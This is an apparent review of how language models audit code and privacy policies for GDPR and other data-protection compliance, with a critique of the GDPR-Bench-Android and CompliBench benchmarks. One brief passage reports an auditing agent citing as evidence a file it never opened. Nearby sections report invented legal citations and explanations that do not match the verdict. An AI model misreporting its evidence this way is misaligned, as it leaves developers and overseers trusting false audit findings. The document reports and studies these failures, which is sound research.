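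Ran and colleagues' collection contains definitions of all the GDPR's articles and more than 1,900 annotated violations. For the device-ID line, the model would probably see Articles 5 and 6 and a few snippets in which other apps read identifiers. Those snippets can mislead it, because more than half of the annotated violations come from one remote-control tool for spying on phones, and the closest match for the employer's harmless line may well come from spyware. Ran and colleagues observed that the model sometimes did worse with irrelevant or conflicting examples than with none. They also appear to have tested the auditor on snippets from its own collection, in which case it could retrieve the correct labels.

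A collection can also hold approved cases. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a WhatsApp tool that finds earlier, approved privacy reviews relevant to a developer's code.

### Letting the model search the repository

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until it is ready to answer. The agent starts with a rule and a repository, which holds all the files of a software project. Ran and colleagues gave their agent one tool to look up an article of the GDPR, one to search the code for a word, and one to run a simple rule-based check on a snippet.

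According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025), human reviewers work in a similar way. They scan the repository for suspicious modules, read those modules line by line, and then match what they find to an article of the law. Each finding needs a file, a line and an article number so that someone else can check both the code and the law.

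Suppose an agent audits the game whose player tapped "no". Its search might go like this:

| Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for `getDeviceId` | One call, in `AdHelper.java` |
| Search for `deviceId` | The same file sends the value to `ads.example.com` |
| Search for `consent` | `ConsentScreen.java` asks the player and saves the answer as `adsAllowed` |
| Search for `adsAllowed` | No other file reads the saved answer |
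| Look up Article 6 | Processing needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent |

The agent can now report that the game sends the identifier to an advertiser whatever the player answers, and cite the exact lines. In the employer's app, the same searches would lead to a device-management module and the employer's own server, so the agent would have good reason for a different verdict on an identical line. It would still miss the violation in the payment app if the marketing department's program is in another repository.

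The agent's conclusions depend on its searches. Ran and colleagues warn that a plain word search can miss a disguised call and lead the agent to conclude wrongly that the code is compliant. Audits also take time. In an experiment in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an agent answered five questions about each of 21 GitHub repositories. The audits took from about 20 minutes to 85 minutes each, and the model accounted for most of that time.

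### Turning the regulation into a program

An auditor can also use a model to translate the law into a program once, then run that program on every case. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Code-as-Auditor*, but it checks written descriptions of what an organisation did, not software.

One example concerns Article 26(2) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), which requires an organisation that outsources the processing of personal data to disclose the details so that people can look them up at any time. An agency outsourced work on 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. A language model judged this compliant because the agency had published them, overlooking the sixteen-month delay.

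Code-as-Auditor splits the judgement into stages:

1. **Translation.** GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, encodes each provision as a small piece of code. The code states when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how the provision affects others, for example by creating an exception.
2. **Verification.** A model scores the code from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria, including whether it follows the logic of the provision and whether every condition has a yes-or-no answer. The generator uses the feedback to revise the code, for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the best version.
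3. **Questions.** The conditions in the code depend on a checklist of questions. For each new case, the system breaks every question down into who, what, when and where, a scheme from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, and adds the names and dates. One question here is whether the agency disclosed the details in June 2020. A model answers yes, no or not stated.
4. **Execution.** Ordinary code combines the answers. If a provision applies and its compliance condition fails, the program reports a violation.

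In the Korean case, the answer is no, so the program reports a violation of Article 26(2). The last stage needs no model, but a model still has to read each case and answer the questions.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on the EU AI Act, the GDPR and PIPA. The European cases came from PrivaCI-Bench, a collection of court cases, privacy policies and invented scenarios. For PIPA, they collected 406 published decisions of the Korean privacy regulator, had GPT-5 summarise them, and checked the summaries against the originals. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right article. The table compares the system with a plain prompt. In both, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The precision figures are approximate and were calculated from F1 and recall.

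| Law | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Plain prompt | 96.0% | about 30% | 46.0% |
| EU AI Act | Code-as-Auditor | 84.5% | about 98% | 90.7% |
| GDPR | Plain prompt | 72.8% | about 31% | 43.5% |
| GDPR | Code-as-Auditor | 74.7% | about 52% | 61.2% |
| PIPA | Plain prompt | 87.5% | about 18% | 29.4% |
| PIPA | Code-as-Auditor | 80.0% | about 42% | 55.3% |

The plain prompt finds most violations but raises so many false alarms that the real violations are hard to pick out. Code-as-Auditor removes many of the false alarms, but its recall is somewhat lower on two of the laws. On the GDPR, about half of its reports are still wrong, and it misses a quarter of the violations. Its F1 was 3 to 12 points higher than that of the best of four other methods of formalizing the law.

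Larger models need this help less. On two tasks from American telemarketing and tax law, GPT-5 scored 90.7% and 78.8% when asked directly. The small model scored 44.6% and 40.3% on its own, and 92.0% and 82.7% with Code-as-Auditor. The translation brought the small model roughly to GPT-5's level, which could suit a company that wants to run a small model on its own machines and keep its code private.

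Without the verification stage, the generated code did not run, but increasing verification from ten rounds to 14 lowered F1 by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 on PIPA. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to overly rigid reasoning. They also acknowledge that verification doesn't establish that the code preserves the meaning of the law. A mistranslated article would cause the same mistake in every case it applies to, but a lawyer can read the translation once and correct it. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which applies a similar method to confidentiality agreements, lets legal experts revise the rules and questions before the system uses them.

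Missing facts are a harder problem. Code-as-Auditor does not report a violation if the facts that would prove it are absent. *Privacy as Permissible Operations* (Dhakar, Sinha and Sural, 2026) makes the opposite choice in a tool that checks websites' privacy policies against India's data-protection act. People wrote the legal rules, a model extracts facts from the policy, and the program tries every possible value of an unknown fact. If any value breaks a rule, it reports a violation. Given the device-ID line and no information about consent, the Indian tool's approach would report a violation and Code-as-Auditor's would not. Code leaves so many legal facts open that this choice could matter more than the quality of the translation. Kim and colleagues suggest using the unanswered questions as a list of what a reviewer still has to find out.

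A model can write the rules for a static analyser, such as a list of sources and sinks, or a query that finds any call to `getDeviceId()` outside the fraud module. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes several security tools that work like this and criticises them for using the model's output without an independent check. If the model leaves out a source, the analyser will miss that source on every run.

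### Finding personal data and describing its use

Some tools use a model for only part of the audit, such as recognising which variables hold personal data. Checks Code Compliance, a Google tool that uses the Gemini model, searches source code for such data. A company can then set its own rules against collecting or sharing particular types, according to Google's *Checks Code Compliance overview*. Google's *How Checks Code Compliance works* reports that the tool classifies data types with 93% precision and 84% recall, and that it may sometimes be inaccurate.

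Suppose an app has 100 variables that hold personal data. At those rates, the tool would label 84 of them correctly and add about six false labels. Later steps would treat the 16 it missed as ordinary data. If violations are as common among the missed variables as among the rest, and the next step catches 90% of the violations that involve labelled data, the whole audit would catch about 76% (0.84 × 0.90). Even a perfect next step would raise that only to 84%. Checking a rule against combining two kinds of data requires both labels, and the tool would have both only about 71% of the time (0.84 × 0.84) if the misses are independent. The misses probably cluster, since a variable called `email` is easier to recognise than one called `c1`.

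*PrivDev* (2026) describes a further step that links the data types a code scanner finds to standard categories of personal data and to GDPR provisions that may be relevant. A developer learns which articles to consider, but not whether the code breaks them.

A model can also describe in plain words what code does with personal data, so that a reviewer can compare the description with the company's privacy notice. Jain, Ghanavati and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions from Android Source Code*, used FlowDroid to trace the data and gave a model the code along each path. The model picked out the relevant statements and wrote a caption saying what the app collects, how it uses the data and why. 71% of the time, privacy experts preferred captions from the best version to ones prepared by developers, although their quality ratings showed no statistically significant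 difference.

A model can describe only the uses of data that the tracing step finds. Jain and colleagues treated every method within six calls of a source as a possible sink, to find uses that FlowDroid's standard list omits, but a search of 500 apps found valid paths for only 10 of the 80 sources they added.

### Answers that change from run to run

A static analyser gives the same report each time it checks the same code with the same rules, but a language model may not. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models search ten small JavaScript projects for security flaws, five times each. They compared the results with the findings of a static analyser sold by their employer, Snyk, so the test measures agreement with that product, not accuracy. Of 158 distinct findings that matched the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five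 runs. Of 161 that did not match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

An auditor can repeat the audit and pool the results. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical runs of a scanner that selects suspicious code by fixed patterns and asks a small OpenAI model to judge it. The patterns selected the same code each time, and the variation came almost entirely from the model's verdicts. On average, three pooled runs found 75.8% of what all ten found, and five found 85.7%. Pooling also collects false alarms, and repetition does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In one of Snyk's projects, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the function only wrote the query to a log. In another project, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed.

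Several models can also vote, as they do in *AudAgent* (2025) on what a privacy policy says. Abrokwah and Ghaleb asked four small models their 30 questions about each of 95 workflow files. All four agreed on 27% of the 2,850 answers, three agreed on 39%, and the rest were split. GPT-5 then broke ties, and people reviewed a sample of what remained. GPT-5 matched the experts on 87% of 79 disputed answers, but it was right on only 48% of 295 answers that people had checked, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Gemma agreed with the final consensus most often but was right on only 25%, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking their answers.

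Translating the law into code removes one source of variation, because the same answers always produce the same verdict. The model's answers to the factual questions can still change, and Code-as-Auditor's F1 on PIPA varied by 3.6 points across three runs. Retrieval and agents don't remove this variation, and an agent may add to it by searching for different words each time.

### Invented legal grounds

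A model can cite a law that does not exist, though the strongest models now rarely do so with statutes. When models cited sections of Thai law from memory in a test in *NitiBench+* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Among small models, Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of its citations and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, or 11.1% after extra legal training.

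Language models find court decisions harder to cite correctly than laws, which matters when an auditor relies on case law to interpret a vague article. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 14.8% of the models' references to laws and 66.9% of their references to precedents were false or misquoted. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its case citations in documents modelled on court filings, a higher rate than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

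Measured rates of fabricated legal citations depend on the list of real laws that researchers check against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) shows that the same text had a rate of between 15% and 21% with one version of a national registry and between 0.1% and 1.1% with a later, more complete one. The earlier version flagged 54 citations, all of which named real articles.

The GDPR has only 99 articles, so an auditor is more likely to cite a real article that does not support its claim than to invent one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should count this as a hallucination too. People make the same mistake. One annotation in Ran and colleagues' dataset marks a line that opens the camera as a violation of Article 32 because the code doesn't document the processing. Article 32 covers security, and the duty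 to keep records is in Article 30.

Retrieval reduces false references by giving the model the actual text, but it does not eliminate them. In the Japanese study, supplying the law lowered the rate of false references for every model. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. In the Thai test, the rate of invented citations with a search tool depended on whether the model searched. Code-as-Auditor's program can report only provisions that somebody has already encoded, so it cannot invent an article during an audit, although it can still apply the wrong one.

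An agent may also invent the evidence it cites from the code. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports that 2 of 402 findings cited a file the agent had never opened. A program can catch this by comparing each finding with the log of the agent's actions.

### Reasons that do not match the verdict

A correct verdict can come with a false explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rightly judged a program vulnerable but took the cause from an outdated comment in the code. A second model, asked to check the explanation, missed the error. In a privacy audit, such a mistake can leave the violation in place. If the auditor reports that the game fails to encrypt the device ID, when the real problem is that it ignores the player's refusal, a developer may add encryption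 and think the violation is fixed.

Asking a model to explain its verdict does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether code met a written requirement, using more than 700 programming tasks that each had a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen suspect that such prompts push models towards finding fault. The longest prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not improve the verdict.

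Hu and colleagues have the model fill in a structured record of its reasoning, which a judge then checks in stages. Code-as-Auditor goes further and computes the verdict from the recorded answers, so the verdict cannot contradict them. An answer may still be wrong, but a reviewer can see which question it belongs to. Retrieval and search supply better material for an explanation but don't ensure that the model bases its verdict on that material.

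### Code that the model does not see or does not finish reading

A model given only a snippet misses whatever is outside it. Ran and colleagues found that models given a single prompt often failed to notice violations without obvious keywords, such as a missing record of consent for processing that happens elsewhere in the code. Retrieving similar cases doesn't supply the rest of the code, and neither does translating the regulation into a program, which can use only the facts it is given. An agent can search for the rest, and Ran and colleagues' agent did better than the single prompts on whole files, though not on single lines.

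A model can also miss violations in code that it could read in full. The largest of Snyk's test projects has 381 lines of JavaScript, yet the best configuration reached an F1 of 40% against the analyser's findings. It reported some examples of a flaw but missed other places where the same flaw occurred. An agent auditing the game could report that the device ID goes to an advertiser and miss a second call that sends it to an analytics company. If the developer fixed only the reported call, the game would still send the identifier without consent.

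## How accurate are language models on data-protection law?

GDPR-Bench-Android, which Ran and colleagues released in November 2025, is the main public test of whether an automated auditor can match code to the GDPR articles it breaks. It contains 1,951 labelled violations of 23 articles, taken from 15 open-source projects, and compares eleven auditing methods. Most of the scores are low. When a method had to name every article that a piece of code broke, the best result was 5.75%. But the benchmark has serious flaws, and some of its figures cannot be right as described, so its scores are weak evidence of how a model would perform on an ordinary company's code.

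### How Ran and colleagues built the test

They started with more than fifty Android projects on GitHub, found by searching for words such as "keylogger", "spy" and "remote access". They kept 15 and deliberately included spyware because its violations are plentiful and clear-cut. They then searched the projects' histories for code changes containing words such as "camera", "location", "log" and "write", which left 64 changes for people to read. Three graduate researchers marked the offending code, named the article it broke and wrote a short explanation. A senior expert in technology and law checked the labels. The work took more than 250 hours, or about eight minutes per violation.

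Code that breaks three articles counts as three violations. The 1,951 violations occur at 887 places in 368 files, an average of about two per place. Four articles account for almost three quarters of the total: Article 6 on lawful grounds (442 violations), Article 5 on the general principles (430), Article 25 on data protection by design (311) and Article 32 on security (254). Article 16, which gives people the right to have errors corrected, appears once.

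Eight of the eleven methods are language models prompted once per item: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Two more build on GPT-4o. One adds similar cases to the prompt, and the other is an agent that can search the code.

The last method, Formal-AST, is a rule-based analyser that Ran and colleagues wrote for comparison. It turns code into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the statements fit together, and records facts such as whether the code collects a device ID or checks for consent. More than 35 rules then combine these facts. For example, if the code collects data without a consent check, Formal-AST reports a violation of Article 6.

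### Two ways to score a list of articles

In the first test, a method takes a file, a module (usually the file's main class) or a few lines, and returns a ranked list of the articles that the code probably breaks. Ran and colleagues call this "localization", although the test supplies the location and the method only has to name the article.

The score is Accuracy@*k*, the share of cases in which at least one correct article is among the first *k* answers. Suppose an auditor examines three files:

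| File | Articles it breaks | Auditor's ranked answer | First correct article |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 32 | 6, 32, 5 | In second place |
| B | 6 | 6 | In first place |
| C | 25 | 5, 6 | None |

Accuracy@1 is 33%, because only one of the three files, file B, has a correct article in first place. Accuracy@2 is 67%, because file A also has a correct article in its top two. The auditor would get the same scores if it left Article 5 out of its answer for file A, since one correct article is enough for a file to count.

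In the second test, the model must list every article that a piece of code breaks. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each article, so a rare article counts as much as a common one. Suppose eight of ten snippets break only Article 6, one breaks only Article 17 and one breaks only Article 32, and the model answers "6" every time. Its F1 is 89% for Article 6 (precision 80%, recall 100%) and zero for the other two articles. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 30%, although eight of its ten answers are right.

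### What the eleven methods scored

| Method | File level, Accuracy@1 | File level, Accuracy@5 | Line level, Accuracy@1 | All articles, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (GPT-4o) | 17.4% | 39.6% | 50.8% | 1.61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 26.2% | 27.4% | 2.59% |
| Formal-AST | 9.8% | 18.4% | 1.9% | 0.95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 9.5% | 28.4% | 36.2% | 3.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% | 3.61% |
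| Retrieval (GPT-4o) | 7.3% | 16.0% | 56.9% | 4.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 24.7% | 40.0% | 5.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.7% | 23.7% | 38.9% | 2.34% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 15.7% | 57.5% | 3.18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.7% | 11.7% | 61.6% | 1.29% |
| o1 | 2.6% | 13.8% | 47.6% | 2.48% |

The agent did best on whole files, where it ranked a correct article first 17.4% of the time. GPT-4o, the model it uses, scored 3.9% with a single prompt. Formal-AST beat all eight plain models on modules, with 9.7%, and all but DeepSeek-R1 on whole files. Its advantage disappears when each method gets five guesses, because its rules seldom produce more than one useful answer.

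The ranking changes at line level. Qwen2.5-72B, which was nearly last on files, came first with 61.6%, and Formal-AST fell to 1.9%. Ran and colleagues explain that Formal-AST's rules look for problems such as a missing permission check, which can't be detected from a single line. The choice of code may also have lowered its score. They describe Formal-AST as an analyser for Java and Kotlin, the main languages of Android apps, but files in those languages contain only 28% of the violations. Another 27% are in JavaScript files and 24% in JSON files, which hold settings and data. The result is therefore weak evidence about rule-based analysis in general. Established tools such as FlowDroid were not tested because they need a compiled app and the benchmark has only source code.

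Ran and colleagues conclude that models are already good enough at line level to help developers spot violations, and that all the methods are better at flagging risks than at exhaustive auditing.

### What an auditor would score without reading the code

A useful baseline for the 61.6% is an auditor that ignores the code and always answers "Article 6", the most common label. The dataset covers 887 places and has 442 violations of Article 6. If it contains no duplicates, as Ran and colleagues state, this auditor would be correct at 442 places, an Accuracy@1 of 49.8%. That is higher than the scores of seven of the eleven methods, including both Claude models, and only 12 points below the best.

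The fixed answer also does respectably on the second test. Its F1 for Article 6 is 66.5% (precision 49.8%, recall 100%), and its F1 for the other 22 articles is zero, so its macro-F1 is 2.9%. Six of the eleven methods scored lower. An auditor that always answered "5, 6, 25, 32" would do far better:

- Article 6: F1 of 66.5%
- Article 5: 65.3%
- Article 25: 51.9%
- Article 32: 44.5%
- macro-F1 = (66.5 + 65.3 + 51.9 + 44.5) / 23 = 9.9%

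The best real method scored 5.75%. The estimate for the four-article answer assumes that Ran and colleagues averaged over the 23 articles in their data, although their formula refers to the total number of GDPR articles, which is 99. If they averaged over all 99, the four-article answer would score 2.3%, but even a perfect auditor could score only 23%.

The published counts don't include the number of files with an Article 6 violation, so the fixed answer's exact file-level score can't be calculated. It would be lower than the agent's 17.4% only if all 442 of those violations fell in fewer than 64 of the 368 files. That is possible but unlikely, so the agent's lead over the other methods probably doesn't reflect much skill, at least if the researchers scored the test as they describe.

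### Scores that do not fit together

The researchers may not have followed the definition of Accuracy@1, under which a file-level score is a whole number of files divided by 368. The retrieval method's 7.34% is 27 files out of 368, but none of the other ten scores matches a whole number of files. Some files may have been left out of the test, or the researchers may have given partial credit. In a related benchmark, the same three researchers define Accuracy@1 as the share of a file's violated articles that the first answer covers, so a file that breaks five articles can earn at most 20%. That rule would help explain why scores are so much lower on whole files than on single lines, since a file usually breaks more articles. It would also lower the fixed answer's score, perhaps by half at line level.

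The accuracy figures for the second test have a similar problem. The formula in the paper's text counts every decision about every article. A typical snippet breaks about two of the 23 articles, so a method that never reported anything would be right about 90% of the time. The reported accuracies, from 2.3% to 13.1%, are far too low for this formula. The paper's introduction calls the measure "exact-match accuracy", the share of snippets for which a method gives exactly the right set of articles. This definition fits the figures better, but only one of the eleven corresponds to a whole number of the 887 snippets.

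Qwen2.5-72B's two results are also hard to reconcile. At line level it put a correct article first 61.6% of the time. If the second test used the same pieces of code, that accuracy would give it an average recall of at least 5% across the 23 articles, even if it recognised only the two most common. Its reported recall is 0.9%. Ran and colleagues attribute the general drop to the difficulty of listing every article, but that doesn't explain why the model would miss the one it had already got right. The two tests must have differed in their input or their scoring.

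The retrieval method's collection of examples includes the test snippets, so the closest match for a snippet should be the snippet itself, with the answer attached. A method with the answers in its prompt should score close to 100%, but this one had a macro-F1 of 4.16%. Either the search excluded the snippet under test, or it worked badly, or something is wrong with the scoring. Ran and colleagues infer from the method's precision, the highest of the eleven, that its reports are very likely to be correct, but that precision was only 7.1%.

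### Spyware, missing lawful code and doubtful labels

Even if its arithmetic were correct, the benchmark would measure something narrower than compliance auditing, because most of its violations come from spyware. One project, a remote-control spying tool called AhMyth, supplies 1,044 of the violations (54%), and the next three projects, two of which are also spyware, bring the share to 76%. Spyware that secretly switches on a phone's camera is easy to recognize as a violation. Most companies' violations are more like that of the payment app whose marketing department reuses data collected for fraud checks, where each line of code looks ordinary.

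People read only the changes that a keyword search found using words like "camera" and "location", so the benchmark underrepresents violations that contain no such word, the kind that models often miss.

The most important gap in GDPR-Bench-Android is that every snippet in it breaks at least one article, so it can't be used to answer Ran and colleagues' question of how reliably models tell compliant code from similar code that breaks the law. Methods lost points for naming the wrong article, but they were never tested on whether they would flag lawful code. The benchmark therefore can't identify an auditor that reports an Article 6 violation on every line of a compliant app, even though such an auditor would be useless to a company.

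The labels are debatable. Ran and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the `getDeviceId()` line in isolation, yet 957 of their 1,951 violations are single lines, each with a definite label. They also acknowledge that they may have missed a consent form elsewhere in a project's code, so some of the 442 Article 6 labels may mark lawful processing.

Other labels are inconsistent or seem to cite the wrong article. For example, a line that opens a phone's camera is labelled under Article 32 for a lack of documentation, which is an Article 30 matter. An answer of "30" would have been legally stronger but scored nothing. Ran and colleagues interpret the label more generously, as a failure to log access or encrypt the images, but the annotation doesn't mention encryption. Elsewhere they show a nearly identical call from the same file labelled 6, 7 and 32, while the first is labelled only 6 and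 32. A model given only the code can't tell which set the annotators chose.

The task is hard partly because the articles overlap. If an app reads a contact list without asking, a lawyer could cite Article 5 (the principle of lawfulness), Article 6 (no legal ground), Article 7 (no valid consent) or Article 25 (no protection by design). Ran and colleagues found that models often switched between Articles 5 and 6. A developer would fix the app in the same way whichever article the auditor named, so the score often greatly overstates the mistake of naming the wrong one. Ran and colleagues had a second expert review each label and settled disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often the experts disagreed, which would show how well a competent person could do on the test.

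### Brazil, Singapore and Canada

Zhang and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, built a similar benchmark called CompliBench for three other privacy laws, with 208 code snippets labelled under Brazil's LGPD, 239 under Singapore's PDPA and 393 under Canada's PIPEDA. An AI system first proposed the articles that each snippet might break, and annotators accepted, corrected or rejected its suggestions. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but reviewers tend to overlook what is missing from a list, so violations that the AI system did not notice may be underrepresented.

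CompliBench tests six models from 2024 and 2025, again once on ranking articles and once on naming all of them. Zhang and colleagues wanted to reward models that perform evenly, so they combined the results in several steps:

1. For each law, they reduce a model's results on each test to one score between 0 and 1, according to how close they are to those of an ideal system.
2. They take the harmonic mean of the two scores and lower it if one is much better than the other.
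3. They take the geometric mean over the three laws, which one bad result pulls down sharply, and lower it again if the laws differ.

The overall score is therefore not a percentage of right answers. It shows only which model came out ahead under these rules.

| Model | Ranking articles | Naming all articles | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.343 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.305 | 0.391 | 0.292 |
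| GPT-4o | 0.294 | 0.396 | 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.092 | 0.369 | 0.085 |
| o1 | 0.072 | 0.352 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.059 | 0.388 | 0.054 |

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about which model performed best. They rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in their abstract, but they single out GPT-4o for its overall stability in their introduction and rank it first in their summary of findings, with a score of 0.541 that appears in none of their tables. The tables support the abstract: applying the published formulas to the scores for each law gives 0.3295 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.2736 for GPT-4o, which match the table of overall scores.

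The models differ much more at ranking articles than at naming all of them. In the ranking test, the model receives a project's address, a file path or line number, and a little of the surrounding code. It has no tools to open the file, and it has to answer with articles, not locations. The experiment therefore doesn't really test Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models understand what the law implies for a snippet better than they can find the snippet in a project. A model may do badly on whole files because it has not seen most of their contents.

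Neither benchmark is a good basis for choosing a model. On whole files in GDPR-Bench-Android, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. In CompliBench's ranking test, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last and GPT-4o came third, although the two benchmarks draw on some of the same projects. The difference may be partly due to the researchers' limits on answer length, which were 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) in GDPR-Bench-Android and 2,048 in CompliBench. Both limits leave plenty of room for a list of numbers, but o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length before they answer. If the limits included that reasoning, some runs would have stopped before the model gave an answer.

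### Models do much better on privacy policies

Language models are far more accurate when they check what a company has written. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with six specialised tools that predate language models. They used the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu, about 52,600 words in total. Each model received either a short prompt or a detailed one that defined the legal terms.

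Two of the tools check whether a policy contains the information that the GDPR obliges companies to give people, such as who the controller is and what rights users have. The researchers worked out the right answers by hand:

| Task | Specialised tool, F1 | Best model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures under Article 13 | 48% (AutoCompliance) | 94% (GPT-5.2, short prompt) |
| Disclosures under Articles 13 and 14 | 68.7% (PolicyChecker) | 89.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt) |

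On the first task, even the weakest combination of model and prompt reached 85%. AutoCompliance missed requirements that a policy expressed in unusual words. Only the language models recognised that one company's promise to verify users' identity before giving them access to their data implies a right of access. The prompt mattered more on the second task, which is more detailed, and GPT-5.2 with the short prompt did worse than the specialised tool.

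The models struggled to find contradictions within a policy. An older tool, PolicyLint, reported five, all false. Together, the models found 18 real contradictions, but most of their reports were wrong, and the best precision was 26.3%. In one false alarm, a model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions. Only three of the 18 real contradictions turned up in more than one combination of model and prompt.

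In Aryal and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.9% on disclosures in privacy policies. In the GDPR code benchmark, it scored about 3.6% on naming the articles that code violates. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the first is an F1 on a few defined requirements and the second is an average over 23 articles with doubtful labels. But better scoring would not close the gap entirely.

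To verify a disclosure, an auditor checks whether a document contains a certain statement, such as the name of the controller in a policy, and the whole document fits into the prompt. But to judge whether an app has a lawful ground for reading a device ID, the auditor may need code from several files and facts that are not in any file.

Privacy policies also use much the same terms as the GDPR, so "we share your data with advertisers" is close to the law's own language. In code, the same fact might appear as `send(url, m)`, and the auditor first has to establish that `m` contains personal data and that the address belongs to an advertiser. *Evaluating Architectural Strategies for Personal Data Detection in Java Source Code* (Falcão, 2026) treats recognising personal data as a research problem of its own.

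People also find it easier to agree about text than about code. When two of the researchers checked the tools' and models' reports of contradictions by hand, they agreed on about 90% of them. In code, annotators have to decide which of several overlapping articles a missing consent check breaks. But the poor results on contradictions suggest that reading code is only part of the problem. Even in text, the models were much less precise when they had to connect two distant sentences and decide whether they conflicted.

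Written descriptions of legal cases lie somewhere between policies and code. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes lawful conduct as well as violations, so it can measure false alarms, which the code benchmarks cannot. But in its GDPR part, the violations are real cases from courts and regulators, while the lawful examples are companies' privacy policies and invented scenarios. A model could therefore learn to tell the two apart by style. Li and colleagues also assume that big technology companies' policies describe lawful practices, on the grounds that the companies wrote them carefully to meet privacy standards.

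### Results from newer models

The models tested on the two code benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. No results for later models appear to have been published. The existing results therefore don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do, though their scores on legal text have risen a great deal. New scores on GDPR-Bench-Android would be limited evidence, because a model that is better at law would not necessarily agree with the benchmark's labels more often.

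The nearest test of a newer model on code is the GitHub workflow audit by Abrokwah and Ghaleb, which covers GitHub's own requirements instead of privacy law. Its advantage is that it includes both files that meet the requirements and files that don't. GPT-5 agreed with the human experts on only 48% of the checklist questions. It found 30% of the cases in which a file failed a requirement, and 41% of the failures it reported were real. Phi-4, a much smaller model from Microsoft, agreed with the experts on 49% of the questions. It found 49% of the failures, but only 27% of those it reported were real. Abrokwah and Ghaleb conclude that models can handle straightforward requirements but not ones that are ambiguous or depend on context. Many of the GDPR's requirements are of the second kind.

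## How do the two methods compare on the same code, and what does combining them gain?

None of the public benchmarks of GDPR violations tested an established static analyser, so they can't show whether a language model or a static analyser is the better auditor. Security research offers better comparisons. Many security flaws have the same structure as a leak of personal data, because a value enters a program at one point and does harm at another. In an SQL injection, for example, text that a stranger types into a web form ends up inside a database command, which lets the stranger change the command. Taint analysis can look for both kinds of problem. Security flaws are also easier to confirm than GDPR breaches, because a researcher can attack the program and see what happens.

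### Three analysers and three models on small projects

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) tested three widely used analysers (SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code) and three models (GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) on ten small C# projects. The projects contained 63 known flaws, such as SQL injection, passwords written into the code and outdated libraries. Each model received a whole project in one prompt.

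The published results are averages over the ten projects, and they understate the analysers' precision. When a tool reported nothing about a project, Gnieciak and Szandala counted its precision there as zero, although it had raised no false alarms. The table instead totals the reports from all ten projects and includes the published averages for comparison.

| Tool | Reports | Real flaws found, of 63 | Recall | Precision | Published average precision |
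|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 21% | 87% | 57% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 33% | 81% | 63% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 67% | 74% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 87% | 74% | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 83% | 74% | 72% |

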